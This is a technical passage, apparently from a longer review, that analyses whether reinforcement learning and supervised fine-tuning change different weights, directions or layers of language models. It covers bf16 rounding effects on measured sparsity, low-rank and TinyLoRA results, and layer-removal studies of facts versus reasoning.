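$$\text{content}=\tfrac12\big[c(F_{\text{SFT}},F_{\text{RL}})+c(S_{\text{SFT}},S_{\text{RL}})\big]-c_0,$$

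$$\text{method}=\tfrac12\big[c(F_{\text{SFT}},S_{\text{SFT}})+c(F_{\text{RL}},S_{\text{RL}})\big]-c_0.$$

Tang and colleagues emphasize the cosine between the parameter updates from learning facts by SFT and learning a skill by RL. This cosine is one of the two terms in the baseline. However close to zero it is, it can't show whether what is taught or how it is taught has the larger effect.

Because orthogonal updates can still produce aligned outputs, the same calculation should use an overlap that takes account of the inputs each matrix receives:

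$$c_\Sigma(A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(A^\top\Sigma B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(A^\top\Sigma A)\,\operatorname{tr}(B^\top\Sigma B)}},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[x^\top x].$$

Researchers could compute $\Sigma$ separately on questions about the facts, on the puzzles and on ordinary text, because two updates might be unrelated on ordinary text but strongly aligned on the questions or the puzzles.

A removal test would connect the geometry to behaviour. It would start with the model that learned the facts by RL and delete the part of its update that lies in the strongest directions of $F_{\text{SFT}}$. In separate copies, it would delete equally large parts that lie in the strongest directions of $S_{\text{RL}}$ or in random directions. If facts have their own directions whatever the method, the $F_{\text{SFT}}$ deletion should harm recall most. If RL has its own directions whatever the content,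 the $S_{\text{RL}}$ deletion should harm recall more than the $F_{\text{SFT}}$ deletion. If neither does more harm than the random deletion, neither content nor method determines which directions in the weights matter for recall.

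## How much of the network does reinforcement learning change?

Two updates could also be separate because they change different weights. If RL changed only a small part of the network, the rest would be free for facts, whatever the angle between the updates. The main support for this idea is Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL left most stored weights unchanged, but later measurements showed that much of this effect came from rounding. There is better evidence that RL can improve a skill by adding very little information to the network, but that doesn't mean it changes few weights.

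### The case for a small subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published models before and after training with seven methods, all of which they call RL, including preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL and trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights stayed the same.

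The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix except for the layer-normalization weights, which hardly changed. Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of those that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm differed too, the overlap was still 2.6 times the chance level.

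When the researchers repeated two runs, freezing the weights that had not changed the first time, training ended at nearly the same weights. To within 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched the original in one run and 90.5% in the other. To within 0.0001, all of them matched. The full match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a whole RL run may move most weights by less than 0.0001. If so, the untrained model would nearly match as well.

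In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed closely, about 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then changed back, and 20% were still different at the end. They think so many weights stay unchanged mainly because the model trains on text close to what it already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%). But many of these comparisons rely on public models, whose exact training settings aren't always known, so differences in learning rate could explain some of the contrast.

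### What the number format hides

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. The gap is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bf16, because the gap between neighbouring values varies with their size. For weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, the gap is less than 0.00001, so the tolerance can miss real changes. When Zhu and colleagues counted every change in the stored value, RL had left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 19%.

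The stricter count probably explains only part of the drop from the earlier figures. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that 5% of the weights in Qwen2.5-7B are smaller than 0.0008 and half are smaller than 0.0099. If the smallest weights are spread evenly around zero, about 12% of all weights are below 0.002, and the tolerance could hide changes only in those. Differences between models and training runs must account for the rest of the drop. The lowest share of unchanged weights, 36%, comes from a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. Three runs from the same starting model, trained on maths or code alone, left between 45% and 54% unchanged.

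Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether RL ignored the unchanged weights or moved them too little to register. Miahi and Belilovsky looked at single training steps instead. Their interest was partly practical, because large RL systems often train and generate answers on separate machines, and the trainer must keep sending out new weights. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on maths with GRPO for 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. So RL was acting on almost every weight, but most of the updates were too small to change the stored value.

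The Adam optimizer helps explain this, because its steps are about as large as the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step can change a weight's bf16 value only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.0008. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, about 95% or more of the weights are larger than that.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in several number formats. Their training software kept an fp32 copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's weights and rounded it to a coarser format for generating answers. The table shows how many weights changed each time the trainer sent new weights during a GRPO run.

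| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

The shares were similar for four other RL setups, including one that trained the model as an agent. So the same training step can look dense or extremely sparse, depending on the format used to examine it.

### How far a single weight has to move

Suppose a weight is near 0.02 and each step moves it by 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a change must exceed about 1/256 of the weight to survive rounding. Here that is about 0.00008, or about 26 steps in the same direction. The exact spacing of bf16 values gives a slightly lower count, about 20 steps. Neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them rounds to the next after moving half that distance, 0.00006.

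If the steps go randomly up and down, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the weight would typically need about 400 steps to get as far. The stored value of a much smaller weight, say 0.0002, can change in a single step. Whether a weight appears to change therefore depends on its size and on how consistently training pushes it in one direction.

In mixed-precision training, small updates add up in the fp32 copy of the weights and eventually change the bf16 values. When training uses bf16 throughout, rounding erases each update that is too small, so many weights may never change.

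When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which confirmed the role of step size. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that fp32 storage removes most of the sparsity but doesn't improve performance. RL can't use much larger steps, because GRPO became unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs when the learning rate exceeded about 0.000005. At the learning rates where RL works well, bf16 evidently hides most individual steps.

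### What survives of the sparsity claim

In fp32, RL changes almost every weight at almost every step, so it isn't confined to a small subnetwork. Since SFT also changes between 81% and 99.4% of the weights, even in bf16, fact and skill updates can't be separate in the sense of using different weights.

The pattern of changed weights at the end of a run still shows which weights RL pushed consistently enough, relative to their size, to change their stored values. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 full-sized steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.003, about 50 times the rounding threshold for a weight of 0.02. If such a weight has the same stored value after that many steps, most of its steps must have cancelled out or been much smaller than the learning rate.

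SFT also changed more of the weights than RL did in two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. SFT left 18.8% of the bf16 weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged. The number format alone can't explain this difference, because both models were counted in the same way. But the difference may come from larger or more numerous steps in SFT, rather than from something specific to learning from rewards.

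The overlap between runs is harder to interpret, because small weights cross their rounding thresholds more easily in every run. Suppose half of the weights are small and each has a 60% chance of changing, while the others each have a 13.4% chance. On average, 36.7% of weights would change, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' runs. Two independent runs would then share 51% of their changed weights, compared with 36.7% if every weight were equally likely to change. The observed overlap is higher, at 60.5%, but this hypothetical example shows that weight size alone could account for much of it. The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found may indicate further structure, unless small weights are concentrated in those rows and columns. A better baseline would compare only weights of similar size.

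Hu and colleagues also found that updates tend to return to the same weights. By the tenth time the trainer sent new weights, 72% to 77% of the changes were in positions that had changed before, although the earlier changes could cover at most about 7% of the weights. They interpret this as a persistent "hot" subspace of often-updated weights. But very small weights, and weights close to a rounding boundary, would change repeatedly whatever the model was learning.

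Rounding can also distort the measured direction of an update. Researchers usually calculate an update by subtracting one saved model from another, often in bf16. For a weight near 0.02, bf16 rounds a change of 0.00005 to zero and a change of 0.00007 to 0.00012. These errors act much like noise and would tend to pull the cosine between a small RL update and any other update toward zero. SFT updates are larger, so rounding should affect them less. Some of the near-orthogonality between updates calculated from saved models may therefore come from how the weights were stored.

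### Nearly full rank, but dominated by one direction

The nearly full rank of RL updates seems hard to square with a result from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They found that a single direction per matrix reproduces almost all of the improvement in reasoning. From the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update, they kept only the strongest component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, and enlarged it until it was as long as the original update:

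$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1}\,\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top=\|\Delta W\|_F\,u_1v_1^\top.$$

Adding this leading component to the original model gave, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This figure is a ratio of accuracies rather than a share of the gain from RL, so it includes accuracy the model already had before RL. For example, one Qwen3-8B model had reached 77% of its final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, after 5% of its training. Even so, if the leading component raises that model from 77% to 99% of its final accuracy, it accounts for nearly all the remaining improvement.

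The two findings are compatible because rank counts directions regardless of their strength. In one RL model, the leading component had 19.3% of the update's length, and therefore only 3.7% of its squared length. The other 96% of the squared length was spread over thousands of weaker directions. The leading component was still unusually strong, since in a random 4096 × 4096 matrix it would have about 3% of the length.

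Rounding can also raise the rank. In this example, the entries are multiples of the gap between neighbouring stored values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.6\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1, because its rows are multiples of each other. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number gives the matrix on the right, which has rank 2. In a matrix with millions of weights, rounding can raise even a very low-rank update to nearly full rank.

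Cai and colleagues consider the dominance of one direction specific to RL, because the same test failed for other methods. The table shows their results on MATH-500.

| Training | Average length of the update | Share of length in the leading component | Accuracy with that component alone, relative to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
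| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on fixed text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

In on-policy distillation, a stronger model guides a smaller model's training on text that the smaller model writes itself. The larger the update, the lower the score. The rescaling puts the whole length of the update into one direction, a change of 10.75 for SFT and only 0.01 for RL. This huge change has probably damaged the SFT model, which keeps 2.5% of its normal accuracy, since base models of this kind can already solve many of the problems. So the test doesn't show how SFT distributes what the model learned.

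When Cai and colleagues kept 90% of the SFT components, which requires hardly any rescaling, relative accuracy was still only 47%, so the leading component's enlargement isn't the only problem for SFT. The size of the SFT update may explain this result too. If the weak directions resemble noise, the weakest tenth, which were removed, have about 3% of the update's length. For SFT that is about 0.3, or 30 times the length of the entire RL update. A fairer comparison would use SFT and RL updates of equal length.

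### What the other directions do

If one direction carries the skill, the others might be noise. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* tested this by interrupting GRPO every ten steps and keeping only the leading component of the update so far. This lowered the models' rewards on the training problems but barely reduced their performance on new ones, so the discarded directions apparently helped mostly with the training set.

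But the leading component alone made models worse at other things. In four models trained only with RL, replacing the full update with the enlarged leading component lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.6 to 3.1 points. Safety scores fell by about 4 points, and instruction following got worse in three of the four models. The researchers conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's knowledge and other abilities.

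Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.6 on MMLU before RL, 74.3 after it, and 71.2 with only the leading component of the RL update. The original model scored highest without any of the update's weaker directions, so the knowledge can't be stored in them. More likely, the enlarged leading component caused the drop, although the weaker directions may offset some of the damage in the full update. A control with a random component of the same size would help to show whether the damage is general or specific to the skill. An update that improves reasoning can apparently impair factual knowledge if it is concentrated in one direction.

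The researchers also argue that the weaker directions must be systematic because their singular values decline steadily. But the singular values of a large random matrix also decline in a nearly straight line, so a steady decline alone doesn't rule out noise.

In another experiment, they trained a rank-1 LoRA with GRPO and compared it with the leading component of the update from full RL training. The cosine between the two was close to zero, although their output directions agreed better than their input directions. Two updates can evidently have a low cosine even when they produce much the same skill, as also happened in Nikolich and colleagues' repeated LoRA runs.

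### Learning with thirteen parameters

If one direction per matrix is enough, RL should also work with far fewer trainable numbers. Schulman and collaborators at Thinking Machines had already found that LoRA of rank 1 can match full training in RL. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, that still means training about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

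$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the two strongest singular directions of the original matrix and their singular values. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many matrices can share the same $v_i$, so a handful of numbers can control changes across the whole network.

With 13 trainable parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on the school maths problems of GSM8K after GRPO and 83% after SFT. With 120 parameters, it scored 95% and 84%. The researchers tried a range of learning rates at every size and chose the best, averaged over three seeds, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference. They report that SFT needs an update 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL.

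The gain on GSM8K from training the 13 parameters is less clear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, but a later table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. If 76% is right, RL added 15 points and SFT added 7. If 88.2% is right, RL added about 3 points and SFT made the model 5 points worse. The table's baselines come from another paper, so both figures could be correct under different prompts or scoring rules. In that case, some of the 15-point gain might come from learning to present answers in the expected form. RL's 8-point lead over SFT doesn't depend on the baseline.

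Harder problems give a more useful estimate. Training on difficult maths problems raised the average score over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with full training. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 produced 87%.

Llama needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and it barely improved with fewer than five. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. Both findings suggest that RL brought out an ability the models already had from pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already know enough to solve the problems and only need to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

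Cai and colleagues found evidence that the change RL makes can be small. When a model with only the leading RL component wrote the first 20 tokens of each answer and the original model finished it, accuracy came close to that of full RL training. Many of the words that differed between the trained and original models were openings such as "Alright" or turning points such as "Wait". A few numbers might well be enough to make such words more likely.

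### Bits of reward and bits of fact

Like Schulman and collaborators, Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to the information in the training signal. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem in each of three passes. At one bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, or 12 per problem. A written solution can supply much more. For example, a 100-token solution with half a bit of surprise per token contains 50 bits.

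This gap is too small to explain a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in update size. The limit on reward information also doesn't explain why 13 numbers are enough. In bf16 they occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so they can hold only a tiny fraction of the information the rewards could have supplied.

The explanation's more convincing claim is that RL separates useful information from irrelevant detail. Suppose some solutions begin with "First" and others with "To start", with no effect on correctness. In RL, each opening appears in both right and wrong answers, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely tend to cancel. SFT always trains the model toward whichever opening the dataset contains, so a small adapter has to use part of its capacity to learn the wording of the solutions.

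However, the SFT solutions came from a dataset, not the model, so the source of the text could explain the result just as well as the loss does. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide evidence on this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a teacher model with RL, then used on-policy distillation to transfer its ability to a model with a TinyLoRA adapter. The adapter retained 84% to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA training in maths, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. On maths, distillation also earned about 10% higher rewards than direct RL with the same number of steps.

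Distillation gives feedback on every token, far more information than one reward per answer. If a tiny adapter could learn only from a sparse signal, distillation should have done worse. The sparsity of the signal seems to matter less than whether the target behaviour is close to what the model already does and whether training uses the model's own text. But the teacher learned its behaviour from rewards, so these experiments don't show that RL is unnecessary.

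New facts, by contrast, can't be reduced to a change in style. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely birthplaces takes about 10 bits, so an adapter with 208 bits could specify at most 20 unrelated birthplaces, however good the training method. Models normally store fewer bits per parameter than the number format allows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives current estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's work with invented facts. For the higher one, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.6 bits in GPT-style models trained on random data.

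According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. At these rates, 13 parameters would hold 13 to 26 bits, enough for one or two birthplaces. A thousand birthplaces would need 5,000 to 10,000 parameters, and a million would need 5 to 10 million. These estimates come from models trained from scratch, so an adapter might need more parameters per fact.

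Facts and skills therefore differ in how much capacity they need as the training material grows. Each unrelated fact requires more capacity, while one change in how a model solves problems can improve its answers to thousands of them. A skill that the model couldn't already perform might take far more than 208 bits, and no one has tested TinyLoRA on one.

This difference doesn't imply that facts and skills use separate parts of the network. Even 10 million parameters are less than 0.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-7B's layers, so a million facts could in principle fit into a small part of the model. SFT can change nearly all the weights, but the amount of new factual information doesn't require it.

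### A skill in the principal directions

TinyLoRA also conflicts with a strong reading of the off-principal view, that RL can succeed only by avoiding the principal directions. It succeeds even though its update lies entirely within the two strongest singular directions of each matrix. The update can strengthen or weaken those two directions, or connect the input of one to the output of the other, but it can't change any of the weaker directions.

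Zhu and colleagues could reply that their theory describes how RL changes the weights when it is free to change all of them. A method can work under a restriction even if unrestricted training would change the weights differently. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a description, but with it they could no longer claim that a skill has to lie outside the directions that SFT uses.

Training only a few parameters may even favour changes along the principal directions. Each parameter must have a large effect on the model's behaviour, and a small change along a principal direction can alter the output for many inputs. Full training adjusts billions of weights, and Adam gives each a step of similar size, so the update spreads over many directions and need not avoid the principal ones. This agrees with *ISO*, which found that RL changes the singular values about as much as an undirected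 update of the same size would.

Step size may explain why TinyLoRA is stable while PiSSA, which also starts from the strongest directions, often collapsed. Training can remain stable under small changes along a sensitive direction but not large ones, and Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size. If so, RL can train the principal directions, but only within a narrower range of step sizes.

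The experiments don't show that the strongest directions are the best place for a small adapter. Using two of them worked slightly better than using one, but adding more made performance worse, possibly because the few trainable numbers became harder to optimize. A useful comparison would be to build the same adapter from weak or random directions, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If these adapters performed as well as the original, the choice of direction would matter little for learning the skill. Testing each version on closed-book questions as well as maths would show whether some directions preserve the model's existing knowledge better than others.

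## Are facts and reasoning changed in different parts of the network?

Updates could also be separate because they change different parts of the network. If SFT stored facts in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, while RL changed the attention matrices or the last layers, a developer could protect either the facts or the skills by freezing the matrices that hold them. Several lines of research seem to support this division, but most of them examine where a finished model computes an answer, which may not be where training changes the model.

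The layer that contributes most to the output may not be the one that training changes most, as a network with two weights shows. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight and adds the result to that input, so the output is $y=(1+a)(1+b)x$. With $a=0.1$, $b=9$ and $x=1$, the output is 11. Removing the second layer reduces the output by 90%, to 1.1, while removing the first reduces it by only 9%. Someone using a removal test would therefore locate the computation in the second layer. But the gradient of $y$ is 10 for $a$ and 1.1 for $b$, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the first layer's weight about nine times as much. Adam would change both about equally.

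### Facts in the middle layers

The idea that MLP blocks store facts goes back to Geva and colleagues (2021), who described these blocks as key-value memories. Meng and colleagues (2022) then used causal tracing to look for individual facts. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle", and then restored parts of the model's original activity to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP blocks in the middle layers had a strong effect, and editing one of their matrices could change the fact. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer to which tracing assigned a fact didn't predict which layer was best to edit. Tracing is probably no better a guide to what ordinary training changes, since training can change every layer at once.

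### The same maths problems taught by both methods

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, ICML workshop, July 2025) compared GRPO with SFT by training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level maths problems with each method, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 for SFT. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers. SFT also changed the MLP blocks in the middle layers more than those in the early layers. The researchers suggest that training mainly changes which tokens attention focuses on, and that SFT may damage stored facts by changing the middle MLP blocks.

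The differences between matrices were modest, particularly for RL. On the researchers' normalized scale, RL changes ranged from about 0.00105 to 0.0014, so the most affected matrices changed about a third more than the least affected. This is close to the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. SFT changes ranged from about 0.04 to 0.07, roughly 40 to 50 times as large as the RL changes. But the learning rate for SFT was 50 times as high, which could explain the whole gap.

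Rounding may have shaped the pattern for RL too, because the models were trained in bf16. A typical RL step could change only stored weights smaller than about 0.00026 in magnitude, compared with about 0.013 for SFT. Unless the software kept an fp32 copy of the weights, the RL measurements partly reflect which matrices contain many tiny weights.

Rajani and colleagues tested their explanation by repeating SFT with parts of the model frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

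| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 80 | 27 | 62 | 18 | 68 |
| GRPO | 40 | 78 | 28 | 59 | 17 | 47 |
| SFT | 42 | 56 | 25 | 58 | 18 | 33 |
| SFT, middle MLP blocks frozen | 42 | 64 | 36 | 57 | 15 | 36 |
| SFT, only query and key matrices trained | 34 | 78 | 26 | 56 | 11 | 26 |

There was little loss of knowledge to explain. SFT lowered the MMLU score by four points and GRPO lowered it by three. The large losses were on GSM8K and in instruction following, neither of which mainly tests stored facts.

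Freezing the MLP blocks selected by causal tracing didn't protect MMLU accuracy. It raised the GPQA score by 11 points over ordinary SFT, but GPQA has only 198 four-option questions, and the other models scored near chance. Reasoning also helps on many of these questions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that facts were better preserved. Rajani and colleagues call the freezing results inconclusive.

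In the freezing tests, the model learned MATH-500 problems just as well when its middle MLP blocks couldn't change, so SFT didn't need to change them to improve at maths. When only the query and key matrices could change, accuracy ended slightly below its starting point, even though both methods had changed these matrices most. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Freezing a block only partly protects the facts stored in it, because training can still change the layers that supply the inputs used to retrieve them. Rajani and colleagues didn't repeat the freezing tests with RL, so we don't know whether RL needs to change the middle MLP blocks.

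### Undoing part of fine-tuning

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of five Llama models on simple questions about places, such as where a person was born, and then reversed some of the weight changes. They tested the models closed-book on other facts. Before training, they sorted the training facts by how often the pretrained model could already complete them, using 21 wordings of each fact and ten samples per wording.

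Training on 1,920 questions often gave worse results than training on 240. The largest reported loss, about 14 points, seems to reflect both the larger dataset and less familiar facts, since it compares 1,920 facts that the model had never completed correctly with 240 that it sometimes had. With facts of the same kind in both runs, Llama-3-8B lost 10 points when the facts were entirely unfamiliar and 6 when they were slightly familiar. With better-known facts, the extra questions lowered results by at most 1.4 points and sometimes improved them. Extra data therefore did harm mainly when it contained facts the model didn't know, which knowledge injection requires.

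To find out which weight changes were responsible, Ye and colleagues calculated the relative change of each weight $i$ from its pretrained value $p_i$ to its fine-tuned value $s_i$:

$$r_i=\frac{|s_i-p_i|}{|p_i|}.$$

They ranked the weights by $r_i$, reset the highest-ranked ones to their pretrained values, and retested the model. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on new questions about the same topics. Each column is for a model trained on facts that the pretrained model had completed correctly in the given share of attempts.

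| Training questions | Weights reset | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | none | 55.3 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
| 1,920 | none | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 1,920 | 5% | 49.9 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| 1,920 | 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 1,920 | 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 1,920 | 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

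Resetting a fifth of the weights improved all five models trained on 1,920 questions, by up to 10 points. Because those weights accounted for more than 90% of the total relative change, Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates from supervised fine-tuning add nothing to the model's knowledge.

That percentage depends heavily on dividing by the original weight, which makes any change to a tiny weight look enormous. Suppose that $N$ weights are spread evenly around zero and all move by the same distance. The $k$th smallest weight then has a relative change proportional to $1/k$, and the top fraction $f$ of the list holds a share of

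$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{fN}1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}1/k}\approx\frac{\ln(fN)+0.58}{\ln N+0.58}.$$

If 8 billion weights all changed by the same amount, the top 1% would hold 80% of the total and the top 20% would hold 93%. The measured shares were about 71% and 92%, so equal changes would produce roughly the same apparent concentration. In that case, the reset weights would hold only a fifth of the update's squared length. It would be more accurate to say that SFT's changes to a fifth of the weights, most of them very small weights, were unnecessary.

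Ye and colleagues didn't compare their reset with resetting a random fifth of the weights. Any reset makes the update smaller, and Altaf found that simply shrinking an update can raise accuracy. Resetting 10% of the weights also raised a score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 57.7% to 59.6%, so the benefit isn't specific to facts.

The reset slightly reduced the model's recall of facts that were new to it. After training on 1,920 of these facts, the model could answer 16.6% of them. Resetting a fifth of the weights to their old values lowered this to 15.2%, a loss of about 27 facts. The weight changes that were useless or harmful for older knowledge may therefore have stored some of the new facts.

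The reset weights were spread roughly evenly across the network. Each of the 32 layers held between 2.8% and 3.8% of them, compared with 3.1% for an even spread. About 80% were in MLP blocks, which also hold about 80% of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers.

Ye and colleagues came closer to showing where the changes mattered by resetting four neighbouring layers at a time, apparently in the models trained on 240 questions. Resetting any group between layers 4 and 27 changed accuracy by less than three points. Resetting layers 0 to 3 reduced accuracy to below 22% in four of the five models, and resetting the last four layers lowered it by 7 to 25 points in three.

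Fine-tuning thus mattered least in the middle layers, where causal tracing finds facts. But it had mostly trained the models to answer questions about facts they had already learned, in a format with special markers around the question and answer. The early layers may have learned to handle those markers, which would also explain why accuracy collapsed when too many weights went back to their pretrained values. This test therefore measures learning to answer on request more than storing facts. Each time Ye and colleagues reset a group of layers, the remaining middle layers could also have compensated.

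### Removing layers from finished models

To find which layers a trained model needs, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and one trained with RL. Maths accuracy fell by 60–80% when they removed critical layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. The same layers were critical in all four versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30%, and no layer stood out in the same way.

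This suggests that post-training uses machinery for maths that pretraining had already built. It doesn't show where RL changed the weights, because RL could have improved the model's maths by adjusting layer 23 itself or by changing the input it receives from earlier layers.

The contrast between maths and recall may also arise partly because maths answers take more steps. If removing a layer leaves each step with a 97% chance of being right, a 50-step solution succeeds $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%, of the time, while a factual answer that takes one such step succeeds 97% of the time. The same damage could therefore make a layer look critical for maths and unimportant for facts.

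Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that the scoring method also matters. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large losses, even though the questions and the facts needed to answer them were the same.

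This complicates their conclusion that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They scored the main knowledge and retrieval tests by probability, but had the models write out solutions to GSM8K problems. On MathQA, a maths test also scored by probability, the losses were small and extended from the early layers into the middle. Even on GSM8K, the layers that mattered most to Qwen3-8B included layer 6 as well as layers 23 and 35. Removing any one of certain attention heads in layer 35 cut accuracy by about 60 points.

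Song and colleagues also swapped attention output matrices between Llama-3.1-8B and a version that had learned to reason through SFT distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Putting one of the original matrices back into the distilled model lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers but had little effect in the later ones. Putting distilled matrices into the original model raised accuracy slightly in the middle layers. So the changes that helped with reasoning were not mainly in the deepest layers, at least for this type of matrix. Some of the accuracy loss could come from a mismatch between matrices from different models, and an RL-trained model might give a different result.

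### Comparing activity across layers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for a division between knowledge and reasoning without removing any part of the network. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions in a fast mode, which allowed only a single letter, and a slow mode, which asked for extended reasoning. They treated accuracy in the fast mode as a measure of knowledge and the gain from the slow mode as a measure of reasoning. On MMLU, the slow mode raised accuracy by an average of 19 points in mathematics but lowered it by 3 in political science.

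For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they then compared each layer's activity in the two modes using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity in each mode, with one row per question and the average subtracted from every column. In its simplest form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

A value of 1 means that the layer arranges the questions the same way in both modes, apart from rotation and scale. Similarity stayed level through the lower layers and declined in the higher ones. Yang, Gao and Wu conclude that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones.

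This pattern has a simpler explanation. In fast mode, the model has to produce a letter next, while in slow mode it has to begin a long explanation. The last layers prepare the next token, so their activity should differ between the modes even if no reasoning takes place there. Small differences between the prompts can also grow as they pass through the network. Similar activity in the lower layers doesn't show that those layers are retrieving facts, since they could just be processing the same question.

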